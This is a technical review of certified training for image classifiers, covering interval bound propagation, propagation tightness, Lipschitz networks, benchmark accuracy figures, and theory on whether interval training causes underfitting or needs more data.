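# Underfitting, over-regularization and sample complexity in certifiably trained networks

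## What is certified training, and how can its lost accuracy be split up?

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a program can later prove that their predictions are stable under small changes to the input. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. An ordinary classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Certified training aims to produce networks for which a separate proof for each image rules out every harmful perturbation up to a stated size.

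Certifiably trained networks misclassify many more ordinary images than conventional networks do, and in the harder of the usual test settings, the robustness proofs cover only 35 to 40% of the images. There are two main explanations. The first is that the training losses constrain the network so tightly that it cannot fit even its training images. The second is that the network can learn to be robust on its training images well enough, but needs far more of them to be robust on new ones. Loosening the loss would address the first problem, and more training data would address the second.

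### Radius, accuracy, verifier

The perturbation radius ε is the size, in a stated norm, of the largest input change under which a prediction must hold. Most results on bound-based training use the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. A radius of 8/255 lets every colour value in the image change at once, each by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the change over the whole image. Radii in the two norms are not comparable. An image from CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

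Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy, its robust counterpart, is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose predictions a verifier proves stable. Correctness is a separate condition because a prediction can be provably stable and still wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and either proves that the prediction holds throughout that radius or returns "unknown". A complete verifier finds a counterexample whenever the prediction is not robust, whereas an incomplete one may return "unknown". Because a verifier can fail on an input that is robust, certified accuracy is only a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and a reported figure is hard to interpret unless the verifier is named.

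### The worst-case loss, from below and from above

Ordinary training picks the network's weights θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Robust training replaces the loss at each image x with the worst loss anywhere within the radius:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label and δ is the perturbation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit this min-max form to Madry and colleagues (2018). Computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard for the usual networks, and training would require computing it again for every image at every step, so everyone approximates it.

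Adversarial training approximates from below. It runs an attack, typically projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on whatever bad input the attack reaches. A worse input may exist that the attack missed. Certified training usually approximates from above, by computing a bound that no input within the radius can exceed. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the relation as a sandwich:

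attack loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ bound-based loss

Many recent methods, including SABR and MTL-IBP, combine attacks with bounds. They train on a loss between the two, which may be lower than the true worst-case loss.

### Interval bounds by hand

The bound that matters most in practice is also the crudest. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound for every neuron over all allowed inputs. It is easiest to carry each interval as a centre and a radius. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the rule for a linear layer with weights W and bias b:

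new centre = W · (old centre) + b
new radius = |W| · (old radius)

where |W| is W with all minus signs dropped. The absolute value is there because a negative weight turns a low input into a high output: the width of the interval grows by the size of the weight, whatever its sign. A ReLU, the common activation that replaces negative values with zero, acts on the two ends of the interval separately, and the new centre and radius follow from the new ends.

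Consider, as an example, a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. The hidden neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The score is h₁ + 0.5 for the correct class and h₂ for the wrong class. The prediction is right as long as the wrong score minus the correct score, d = h₂ − h₁ − 0.5, is below zero. The input is (1, 0.5), and ε is 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
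|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| h₁, after ReLU | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| h₂, after ReLU | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 to 1.5 |
| d = h₂ − h₁ − 0.5 | −1.25 | 1.75 | −3 to 0.5 |

The upper bound on d is 0.5, which is above zero, so IBP cannot certify this input. The input is still robust, because the true maximum of d is −0.5. For d to reach 0.5, h₂ would have to be at its maximum, which requires x₁ = 1.5, while h₁ was at its minimum, which requires x₁ = 0.5. No single input meets both conditions, but IBP allows the combination because it bounds each neuron separately and ignores their shared inputs. The true range of d has width 2 and the IBP interval has width 3.5, so their ratio, called the propagation tightness, is about 0.57. Mao and colleagues draw a similar network, with a true maximum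 of −0.3 and an IBP bound of 0.6.

A complete verifier would settle this by splitting it into cases. Only one neuron is in doubt, because x₁ − x₂ can be positive or negative. If it is positive, d equals −2x₂ − 0.5, which is at most −0.5. If it is negative, h₂ is zero and d equals −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, which is at most −1. Both are below zero, so the proof is complete. Real verifiers use the same method, called branch and bound, with better bounds and splitting rules. In the worst case, each neuron in doubt doubles the number of cases, so the method is far too slow to run inside a training loop, and benchmark studies allow it up to 1,000 seconds per image after training.

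IBP training computes the loss from IBP's upper bound on d. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + eᵈ), which increases with d, so an upper bound on d gives an upper bound on the loss. At the unperturbed input, d is −1.5 and the loss is 0.20. If an attack stops at (1.2, 0.2), where d is −0.9, adversarial training uses a loss of 0.34. The true worst-case loss is 0.47. The IBP loss is 0.97, about twice the true value, and gradient descent will change the weights to reduce it even though the network already classifies every allowed input correctly. With more classes, the computation is the same, with one score difference for each wrong class.

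### The other route: limiting how fast the scores can move

A network can also carry its certificate in its architecture. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For a classifier with that property in the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues state the certificate as

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

where the margin is the top score minus the runner-up. The √2 comes from geometry. If the vector of scores moves a distance s, the most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the top score by s/√2 and raise the runner-up by s/√2, which closes it by √2 · s in all. The scores can move at most L times the size of the perturbation, so a perturbation smaller than the certified radius cannot close the gap. With scores of 1.4 and 0.5 and L = 1, the margin is 0.9 and the certified ℓ2 radius about 0.64. In the ℓ∞ norm both scores can move by the full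 s, and the divisor becomes 2 · L.

Every standard feed-forward network has some Lipschitz constant, but it is hard to find a small one. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU's is 1. In an unconstrained network, the product tends to be enormous, which makes the certificate nearly useless. A 1-Lipschitz network avoids this by keeping each layer's constant to at most 1, which limits the whole network's constant to 1 as well. Computing the certificate then takes a single forward pass and no separate verifier. In Brau and colleagues' plots of both kinds of network around one CIFAR-10 image, the ordinary network starts with a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, while the 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24.

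A 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins gives correct certificates, but the certified radii are almost zero, so training still has to increase the margins. The losses used for these networks do this directly, without propagating intervals. Comparing 1-Lipschitz networks with IBP-trained ones is useful because both must be provably robust, but the constraint comes mainly from the architecture in 1-Lipschitz networks and mainly from the loss in IBP-trained ones.

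### How much accuracy goes missing

The cleanest figures come from Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, who retrained the main methods in one codebase, on one seven-layer convolutional network, and certified them with the verifier MN-BaB. On the CIFAR-10 test images they report:

| Training | Radius (ℓ∞) | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
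| Standard | none | 91.27% | – | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

Relative to standard training, IBP loses 24 points of natural accuracy at 2/255 and 43 points at 8/255, while adversarial training loses 3 and 13. So most of the loss comes with the step from resisting attacks to being provably robust. That step is large, because almost none of an adversarially trained network's predictions can be certified. The "about 0%" for adversarial training rests on only ten images, none of which the verifier could settle in 1,000 seconds each, but De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, checked 500 test images for a similar network at 2/255 and certified 1.2%. The results at 8/255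 are odd because the IBP network withstands attacks about as well as the PGD network, yet its natural accuracy is 30 points lower.

Better tuning and newer losses change these results mostly at the small radius. Kaulen and colleagues searched more widely over the settings of plain IBP and reached 69.18% natural and 55.99% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 50.98% and 35.35% at 8/255. Melis and colleagues, who combine IBP with guidance from an adversarially trained network, report 79.21% and 65.08% at 2/255. Their certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.84%, half a point above the IBP baseline. SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz architecture built for the ℓ∞ norm, does better at 8/255, with 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy.

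### Splitting the error

None of these test figures can tell the two explanations apart. For that one has to look at the training images as well. Certified error is 100% minus certified accuracy, and the certified generalization gap is training-set certified accuracy minus test-set certified accuracy. Then, always,

test certified error = training certified error + certified generalization gap

provided the radius and the verifier are the same throughout. A network that does badly on its own training data is underfitting. One that does well there and much worse on new data is overfitting.

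Suppose two networks both reach 35% certified accuracy on test data, which is a certified error of 65%. Network A reaches 38% certified accuracy on its training data, so its test error splits into 62 points of training error and a 3-point gap between training and test error. Network B reaches 90% on its training data, so its test error splits into 10 points of training error and a 55-point gap.

If the cause is over-regularization, where the training loss constrains the network more than robustness requires, certified networks should look like A. Loosening the loss should raise certified accuracy on the training data, and test accuracy should rise with it. More data of the same kind should help little, because closing the gap between training and test accuracy would still leave A at 38%, unless the extra images also helped it to fit. If the cause is too few samples, certified networks should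 look like B. Extra data should then raise test accuracy towards training accuracy, which is 55 points higher, whereas a looser loss would address a training error that is already small.

The identity only divides up the lost accuracy, though, so a split like A's does not show what caused it. Underfitting can come from an over-strict loss, a network that is too small, or an optimizer that gets stuck. It can also come indirectly from a shortage of data, because someone who sees a network overfit will strengthen the regularization until it stops, and the result then looks like A. Mao and colleagues made this kind of adjustment when building their benchmark. They found that models trained with published settings often overfit strongly, and they searched over an added penalty on the size of the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched. For plain IBP the chosen penalty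 was tiny at 2/255 and zero at 8/255, so the concern applies less to the large radius. Choosing settings by their score on the test set, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as common practice in the field, also distorts the split, because it inflates test accuracy and makes the gap look smaller than it is. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, the trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy were worse in every comparison at 2/255 and in nearly all at 8/255.

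Training certified error can also include verifier slack, which does not come from the network's fit. Slack is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly but the verifier cannot prove, like the input in the toy example. It is hard to measure exactly, but it is at most the accuracy under attack minus the certified accuracy, because no sound verifier can certify an input on which an attack has succeeded. For the IBP-trained network at 2/255 in the CTBench tests, slack is at most 0.11 points under MN-BaB. It is less than 2 points even with IBP itself as the verifier, which certifies 54.22%. Slack therefore explains very little of the accuracy that plain IBP training loses.

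The measured certified accuracy of a network trained on a mixture of attack loss and IBP loss depends heavily on the verifier. Mao and colleagues certified a single MTL-IBP network at 2/255 with several verifiers. IBP certified 0.62% of the test images, a tighter incomplete method 23.31%, and MN-BaB 64.41%. Accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound on certified accuracy, was 67.69%. Measuring such a network's certified accuracy on the training set with IBP alone would therefore give a figure near zero and suggest severe underfitting, even though the network may fit its training data quite well.

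## How can training on interval bounds over-regularize a network?

IBP verifies most networks poorly but works well on networks trained on its bounds. In the CTBENCH runs at 2/255, IBP certified almost no test images for the MTL-IBP network, but for the plain IBP network it certified nearly as many as MN-BaB did. The bounding rule is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the weights. Training on interval bounds pushes a network towards weights for which those bounds are nearly exact. According to the over-regularization diagnosis, few weight settings have this property, and a network restricted to them fits its data badly.

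Mao and colleagues developed the theory behind this diagnosis in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. In a revision of November 2026, they restated several theorems and checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs step by step. Most of the theorems concern deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no ReLU between them. Such a stack can compute only what a single matrix can, so it isn't a practical image classifier. But its worst-case behaviour has an exact formula, which makes it easy to see how loose IBP's bounds are and why.

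### Two radii for one network

Take a network with two layers, W₁ and then W₂, whose inputs may each move by up to ε. Input j affects output i through every hidden neuron. The path through one hidden neuron contributes the product of its two weights, the one coming in from input j and the one going out to output i. The true effect of the input on the output is the sum of these path products, signs included. An adversary can push each input in whichever direction raises the output, so the output can move by

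optimal radius = |W₂W₁| · ε

where ε stands for a column with the radius in every position, and the bars drop the minus signs from the finished product. IBP goes one layer at a time. Its radius is |W₁| · ε after the first layer, and after the second it is

IBP radius = |W₂| · |W₁| · ε

The formulas differ only in when they take absolute values, which is after summing over the paths for the optimal radius and before summing for the IBP radius. Since |a + b| is never more than |a| + |b|, the IBP radius is always at least as large as the optimal one. Both boxes are centred on the network's actual output. With more layers, the formulas have the same form but longer products. Propagation tightness τ is the optimal radius divided by the IBP radius, computed separately for each output.

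For example, let W₁ and W₂ both be the matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. The hidden neurons are h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are z₁ = h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ and z₂ = h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂, so each output has an optimal radius of 2ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of 2ε and adds the two, so each output gets a radius of 4ε and τ = 2ε/4ε = 0.5. The two x₂ terms in z₁ cancel, but IBP still adds 2ε for them because it passes on only the widths of h₁ and h₂, without the fact that x₂ moves them in opposite directions.

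Suppose the output is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's, and call its distance below zero the margin. The prediction is robust if the margin exceeds the optimal radius, but IBP can certify it only if the margin exceeds the IBP radius, which is the optimal radius divided by τ. At τ = 0.5, the network therefore needs twice the margin that robustness requires. Gradient descent on the IBP loss can close this gap by raising τ or by making the function flatter so that the outputs move less, and either way the loss over-regularizes the network.

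### What exact bounds demand of the weights

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant when τ = 1, which means IBP is exact. They show that a network of two linear layers is propagation invariant if and only if, for each input and output, all nonzero path products between them have the same sign, so none cancel. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, but some other networks do too.

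The condition τ = 1 is stricter than it looks because it constrains the signs of the entries of W₂W₁. Suppose every hidden neuron has nonzero weights to two given inputs and two given outputs. Each neuron then has four path products, and multiplying them together uses each of its four weights twice, so the result is a square and therefore positive. If τ = 1, each path product has the same sign as the corresponding entry of W₂W₁, so the product of those four entries is also positive. The signs of any three entries therefore determine the sign of the fourth.

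Applied across a whole d × d matrix, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs free, because the signs in the first row and first column determine all the others. With d = 10, that is 19 signs out of 100, or about 500,000 sign patterns out of roughly 10³⁰. Any two rows must either agree in every sign or disagree in every sign, so two outputs that respond in the same direction to one input must do so for every input. For example, if blue at the top of a picture raised the scores for both "ship" and "aeroplane" in such a network, blue at the bottom could not raise one score and lower the other.

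The sign restriction depends on the assumption that the weights are nonzero. If W₁ is the identity matrix, which passes each input to a separate hidden neuron, then W₂ can be any matrix and IBP is still exact. Sparse connections can therefore avoid the restriction, but a sparse network needs more neurons because each one does less. ReLU networks are also somewhat less restricted, because different inputs activate different neurons and the effective matrix changes from region to region. Adding layers tightens the restriction, because each entry of the product then sums over more paths, all of which need the same sign.

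The count also applies only when τ is exactly 1. The theorems do not give the loss of expressiveness at, say, τ = 0.8, and that loss is hard to guess from the case τ = 1.

### Random weights start out loose

Before training, bounds are nowhere near exact. For a two-layer linear network with independent Gaussian weights centred on zero and a hidden layer of width w, Mao and colleagues derive

τ = √π · Γ((w + 1)/2) / (w · Γ(w/2)), which is close to √(π / 2w) for large w

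where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-integers. (Here τ is the ratio of the two expected radii, which can differ from the expected ratio.) The square root comes from cancellation. IBP adds up w absolute values, so its radius grows in proportion to w. The true effect of an input is a sum of w terms with random signs, which behaves like a random walk and grows only like √w. At width 2 the formula gives 0.79. At width 500, the penultimate layer of the seven-layer network common in this field, it gives 0.056, which means that the IBP box is about 18 times too wide.

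Depth makes the IBP box even looser. For a network of L layers, τ is at most the two-layer value for the width of the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. The proof groups the layers into consecutive pairs, each of which contributes one factor to the bound. With seven linear layers of width 500, τ is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002, so the IBP box is more than 5,000 times too wide.

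Rescaling the initial weights does not raise τ, because it multiplies both radii by the same number. Shi and colleagues designed an initialization, now standard for IBP training, that keeps the IBP boxes at a constant size from layer to layer. It prevents the bounds from exploding at the start of training, but τ falls with depth exactly as before.

Adding a ReLU raises τ slightly, by a factor that approaches √2 for wide layers, because a random hidden neuron is off with probability one half at a given input, which reduces the effective width to about w/2. Simulations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

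### Does IBP training raise tightness?

The earlier example suggests why it should. If we replace both matrices with √2 times the identity, the network still computes 2x₁ and 2x₂, but the IBP radius falls from 4ε to 2ε. This lowers the IBP loss without changing the function, so minimizing that loss favors weights without cancelling paths.

Mao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for deep linear networks. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss at radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss and R(ε) − R(0) is the loss added by the perturbation. The gradients of this added loss and of τ have an inner product of zero or less. A small gradient descent step on the added loss therefore cannot reduce τ, to first order. The theorem does not cover the ordinary loss R(0), and a step that lowers R(0) may reduce τ.

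The assumptions are heavy. Input values must lie between −1 and 1. A single τ must relate every entry of the optimal matrix |W_L ··· W₁| to the matching entry of the IBP matrix |W_L| ··· |W₁|, and it must keep doing so as the weights change slightly. All the entries of the IBP matrix must be positive. Finally, the entries of the optimal matrix must be much less sensitive to the weights than those of the IBP matrix: the relative gradient of each entry (its gradient divided by its value) may be at most c times the relative gradient of its IBP counterpart, where c is below 1 and satisfies

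2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c

and M is the largest row sum of the optimal matrix, or how far an output can move when every input moves by 1. For M = 10, c can be no larger than about 0.046.

This last assumption fails in the simplest case, a two-layer linear network whose weights can all change freely. Each weight lies on only one path between a given input and a given output, so changing it shifts the optimal entry and the IBP entry by equal amounts, apart from sign, and the two gradients have the same length. The optimal entry is τ times the IBP entry, with τ below 1, so its relative gradient is 1/τ times as large, whereas the theorem requires it to be smaller. No network of this kind therefore satisfies the assumptions. In a deeper network a weight can lie on many paths, so one would have to check whether the assumptions hold. Checking the theorem in Lean can confirm that its conclusion follows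 from its assumptions, but not that any particular network meets them.

So the claim that IBP training raises τ rests mostly on the mechanism in the example and on measurement. Mao and colleagues trained small convolutional ReLU networks with IBP and found that τ rose with the training radius, reaching 0.98.

### Narrow layers inflate boxes

Although width lowers τ at initialization, the same theory recommends wide networks because of how narrow layers affect boxes. Suppose that images of 3,072 values vary along only 100 directions. A layer of 100 neurons can compress each image and the next layer can restore it without loss, but these two layers do not restore a box.

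Mao and colleagues calculate how much the box grows when d-dimensional inputs pass through a layer of width k that retains k random directions. On average, IBP multiplies the radius by about 2k/π. Even the optimal box grows, by a factor of roughly √(2k/π) when d is very large. For k = 100, those factors are about 64 and 8. Only the growth of the optimal box is a real loss of robustness. It occurs because each restored pixel depends slightly on all the other pixels, and an adversary can push them all in the harmful direction at once. If the layer is as wide as the input, however, both matrices can be the identity, which leaves the box unchanged.

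A narrow network trained with IBP therefore either has inflated boxes or loses some of the directions that carry information. Random directions are a pessimistic choice because a trained layer could use directions closer to the pixel axes, and restoring an image is harder than classifying it. The prediction about architecture has still held up. In IBP-trained networks, certified accuracy on the training set rises with width, but peaks at seven layers as depth increases.

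### Tightness in ReLU networks

With ReLUs in the network, the optimal box is too expensive to compute except in small cases. Mao and colleagues therefore define a local tightness for each input. As long as the perturbation is small enough that no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear one with the inactive neurons deleted. For two layers,

local τ = (row sums of |W₂DW₁|) / (row sums of |W₂|D|W₁|)

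where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one.

The two-neuron classifier from the introduction to interval bounds shows how local tightness is calculated and when it becomes inaccurate. At the input (1, 0.5), both hidden neurons are active, and the score difference is h₂ − h₁ − 0.5. The two paths from x₁ cancel, and the two from x₂ add up to −2. The optimal row sum is therefore 2, while the IBP row sum is 4, so the local τ is 0.5. This equals the true tightness for every radius up to 0.25. At the introduction's radius of 0.5, h₂ can switch off and the true tightness is 0.57, so the local value is 12.5% too low.

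Errors in trained networks seem to be much smaller. Mao and colleagues compared local tightness in three-layer convolutional networks with exact values, which they computed by mixed-integer programming, an exhaustive method practical only for small networks. On MNIST, with networks trained at a radius of 0.05, the relative error was at most 0.5% for radii up to the training radius and 2.2% at twice that radius. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for an adversarially trained network, while local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high for an IBP-trained network. The close agreement makes sense because only around 1% of the neurons in such networks can switch within the usual radii.

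In the CIFAR-10 check, the paper cites a radius of 0.01 as larger than 8/255, but 0.01 is only about 2.6/255. The comparison therefore supports local tightness near the smaller benchmark radius but provides little evidence about the larger one. Errors of a few per cent would matter little anyway, because τ ranges from about 0.001 in adversarially trained networks to nearly 1 in IBP-trained ones.

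### Must a tight network underfit?

The high τ that IBP training produces does not by itself show that IBP-trained networks underfit, because τ is a property of the weights, not of the function they compute. The two versions of the 2x₁, 2x₂ network have τ of 0.5 and 1, but they compute the same function and so would fit any dataset equally well.

τ does not measure robustness either. A single linear layer always has τ = 1, even when its weights are so large that a tiny perturbation changes the prediction. Conversely, a network with a low τ can be robust on many inputs, and a better verifier than IBP may be able to prove it. Mao and colleagues conclude that high tightness is neither necessary nor sufficient for high certified robustness.

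High τ and low accuracy tend to occur together, but both could be effects of the IBP loss. That loss also rewards flat functions, and excessive flatness would reduce accuracy even if τ never changed. Some of Mao and colleagues' results also suggest that τ explains only part of the drop in accuracy. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST using IBP at a radius of 0.1, and widened the layers from 100 to 400 neurons. Certified test accuracy, measured with MN-BaB, rose from 67.71% to 79.89% and natural accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31%, while τ fell only from 0.871 to 0.803, so the wider network was still very tight.

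The inference also depends on the premise that, at the sizes people train, no tight network can compute a good enough classifier. Some results on what interval-certifiable networks can represent support this premise, and others count against it.

### Good interval-certifiable networks exist

By the classical universal approximation theorem, a neural network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded region. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved a version for interval bounds in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function f on such a region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP lower and upper bounds on every box inside the region are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. A box may be a single point, so the network also approximates f in the ordinary sense.

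The proof constructs the network by cutting the range of f into thin horizontal slices and representing each slice by a sum of "bumps". Each bump is a small subnetwork that outputs 1 on one rectangular block of a grid and drops to 0 before the neighbouring grid points. A clipping step keeps each slice's interval between 0 and 1, so the imprecision from one slice cannot exceed that slice's height. At most four slices contribute imprecision on a given box, and making the slices thinner brings the total below δ.

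Baader and colleagues also give a small example of why the weights matter. Their function f is 1 for inputs below 0, falls linearly to 0 at input 1, and stays at 0 after that. They construct two ReLU networks that compute f exactly. For inputs between 0 and 1, IBP gives the correct output range of 0 to 1 for one network and a range of 0 to 1.5 for the other.

A trained network is itself a continuous function, so the theorem implies that for any network there is another that makes the same predictions on a given test set and that IBP can certify about as well as a complete verifier could certify the original. For example, the adversarially trained CTBENCH network at 8/255 has a natural accuracy 30 points above that of the IBP-trained one. There is an equally accurate network for which IBP alone can prove about as much robustness as the adversarially trained network has, though nobody knows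 how much that is.

It also follows that whether interval bounds over-regularize a network depends on its size and on the optimizer. When a network's bounds are nearly exact, its IBP loss almost equals its true worst-case loss. With unlimited size and a perfect optimizer, the lowest achievable IBP loss would match the lowest achievable worst-case loss, so there would be no over-regularization. Baader and colleagues conclude that when training fails to find a network with nearly exact bounds, either the network was too small or the optimizer did not succeed.

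The network this construction produces may be impractically large. For an input with 3,072 values, each bump takes 18,431 ReLUs in 15 layers. The number of bumps depends on the grid, and a grid with two cells along each axis has 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cells. Baader and colleagues leave open how large the network needs to be and how hard it is to find by ordinary training. A better construction might need far fewer neurons, at least for functions as structured as image classifiers.

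Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, studied how hard such networks are to build. They first extended the theorem to almost every activation function in use, including the sigmoid and tanh. The extension requires that the activation, or some small combination of copies of it, rises from one finite limit to another. Multiplying the input of such a function by a large number turns it into an approximate step, and subtracting one step from another gives a bump. This construction is also exponential in the size of the domain.

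Wang and colleagues then showed that, under the standard assumption that coNP is not contained in NP, no efficient method can turn every network into an equivalent one with nearly exact interval bounds. If such a method existed, one could efficiently approximate any network's output range by converting the network and running IBP over its whole input region. But they proved that approximating this range is harder than any NP-complete problem for networks with outputs between 0 and 1, whenever the tolerance is below one half. Making a network provably robust by intervals is therefore hard even when the network is already robust.

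The hardness result concerns the worst case over all networks, including contrived ones that encode logical puzzles. Certified training can look for any function that classifies photographs well and does not have to convert an arbitrary network. Some of these functions may be easy to bound. The hardness result therefore does not rule out good interval-trained networks of moderate size, though the existence theorem does not guarantee them.

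### Functions that interval bounds cannot capture exactly

Other theorems, by contrast, establish limits on what interval analysis can prove. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, give an example with three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2, labelled negative, positive and negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. They show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer achieves this. But no ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP prove this robustness for all three points and all those radii.

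A continuous classifier that is robust right up to the midpoints must output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where the label changes. Their main theorem states that if a network gives the same output at two different inputs, some interval strictly between those inputs has IBP bounds that include that output. So some interval strictly inside −1 to 1 has bounds that include 0, and IBP cannot prove that the label stays positive on it.

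The existence theorem makes it hard to accept this impossibility as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, which is how Mirman and colleagues present it. The tent-shaped function f(x) = 1 − |x| classifies all three points correctly. A network that approximates f with tolerance δ, built as Baader and colleagues describe, gives interval proofs at all three points for every radius below 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, IBP certifies every radius below 99% of the maximum. The impossibility applies only to radii very close to the maximum, so it would matter for image classification only if images of different classes lay almost exactly two radii apart.

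A remark at the end of their paper also counts against the explanation. The proofs cover ReLU and similar activations that never decrease, but not others such as the absolute value. In preliminary experiments, networks with these other activations were no easier to train or certify. Mirman and colleagues suspect that a broader impossibility theorem exists, but it is at least as plausible that the limits they proved were never what made the networks hard to train or certify.

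According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), the only piecewise-linear functions of one variable that a ReLU network can compute with exact IBP bounds are those that always rise or always fall, which excludes the tent. Tighter methods that still bound each neuron separately can be exact for more functions of one variable. But even the tightest of them cannot give exact bounds for max(x, y), the larger of two numbers, in any finite ReLU network, although one ReLU is enough to compute it. Switching from IBP to a somewhat tighter relaxation during training would therefore not remove the limit, and the paper suggests that training may need methods that bound several neurons jointly.

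The most informative of these results for networks of practical size may be one about shallow networks. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and require IBP to prove robustness only out to a radius α, which can be well below the maximum of 1. A network with a single hidden layer cannot do this for 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up), however many neurons it has. This makes it impossible from 9 points at half the maximum radius, and from 25 points at a tenth of it. Without the requirement of interval proofs, one hidden layer can classify any number of such points robustly. Requiring tight bounds therefore limits what these networks can fit even at radii well below the maximum. Mirman and colleagues do not prove a similar limit for networks with more layers.

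## Do interval-trained networks fit their own training data?

Comparing certified results on the same network's training and test images, using the same verifier, is the clearest way to tell underfitting from a shortage of data. Papers on interval training seldom report both results, so most of the evidence is indirect. It suggests that IBP-trained networks fit their training data poorly at radius 8/255, and that some networks at smaller radii also overfit.

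### Fit falls with depth and rises with width

Mao and colleagues came closest to a direct measurement in their study of tightness (τ). They trained convolutional networks with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and recorded certified training accuracy, the share of training images that IBP could certify afterwards. When they increased the depth from 3 layers to 13, this accuracy rose up to seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network can normally compute more functions and so should do at least as well on its training data. Meanwhile, τ dropped quickly up to seven layers and then climbed. When they varied the width of the standard seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual size, certified training accuracy rose steadily, though by less and less, and τ slowly declined. They plot these results without printing the values, so the experiment supports claims about the direction of the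 changes but not about the level of accuracy or tightness.

Too few training images cannot explain the fall beyond seven layers, because all the networks trained on the same images and the deeper ones did worse on those images. Either the IBP loss constrains deep networks more, or the optimizer works less well on them. Mao and colleagues favour the first explanation. Depth lowers the initial τ much more than width does, so IBP has to change a deep network's weights much more before the bounds become usable.

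Poor optimization could also produce this pattern. If the optimizer fails to find a good fit, it may end at a network in which most neurons are off. Such a network has few paths left to cancel each other, so its τ would be high because training failed. Training the same deep networks without IBP would help separate the two explanations, but Mao and colleagues report no such control.

There is some theoretical support for the benefit of width. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) analyses IBP training of a two-layer ReLU network by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. If the network is wide enough and the radius is small enough, it reaches zero robust error on its training data with high probability. So a perfect fit is possible in principle with the IBP loss. The theorem does not cover seven-layer networks or establish whether a radius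 of 8/255 is small enough for photographs.

Wider networks also do slightly better on test images. Mao and colleagues report these results, using MN-BaB for certification. SABR trains on IBP bounds for a small box around a point found by an adversarial attack, and IBP-R adds a penalty based on IBP bounds to adversarial training.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Width | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
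|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 1× to 4× | 98.83 → 98.86 | 98.10 → 98.23 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 1× to 4× | 97.44 → 97.66 | 93.26 → 93.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 1× to 2× | 67.93 → 68.06 | 55.85 → 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1× to 2× | 79.24 → 79.89 | 62.84 → 63.28 |
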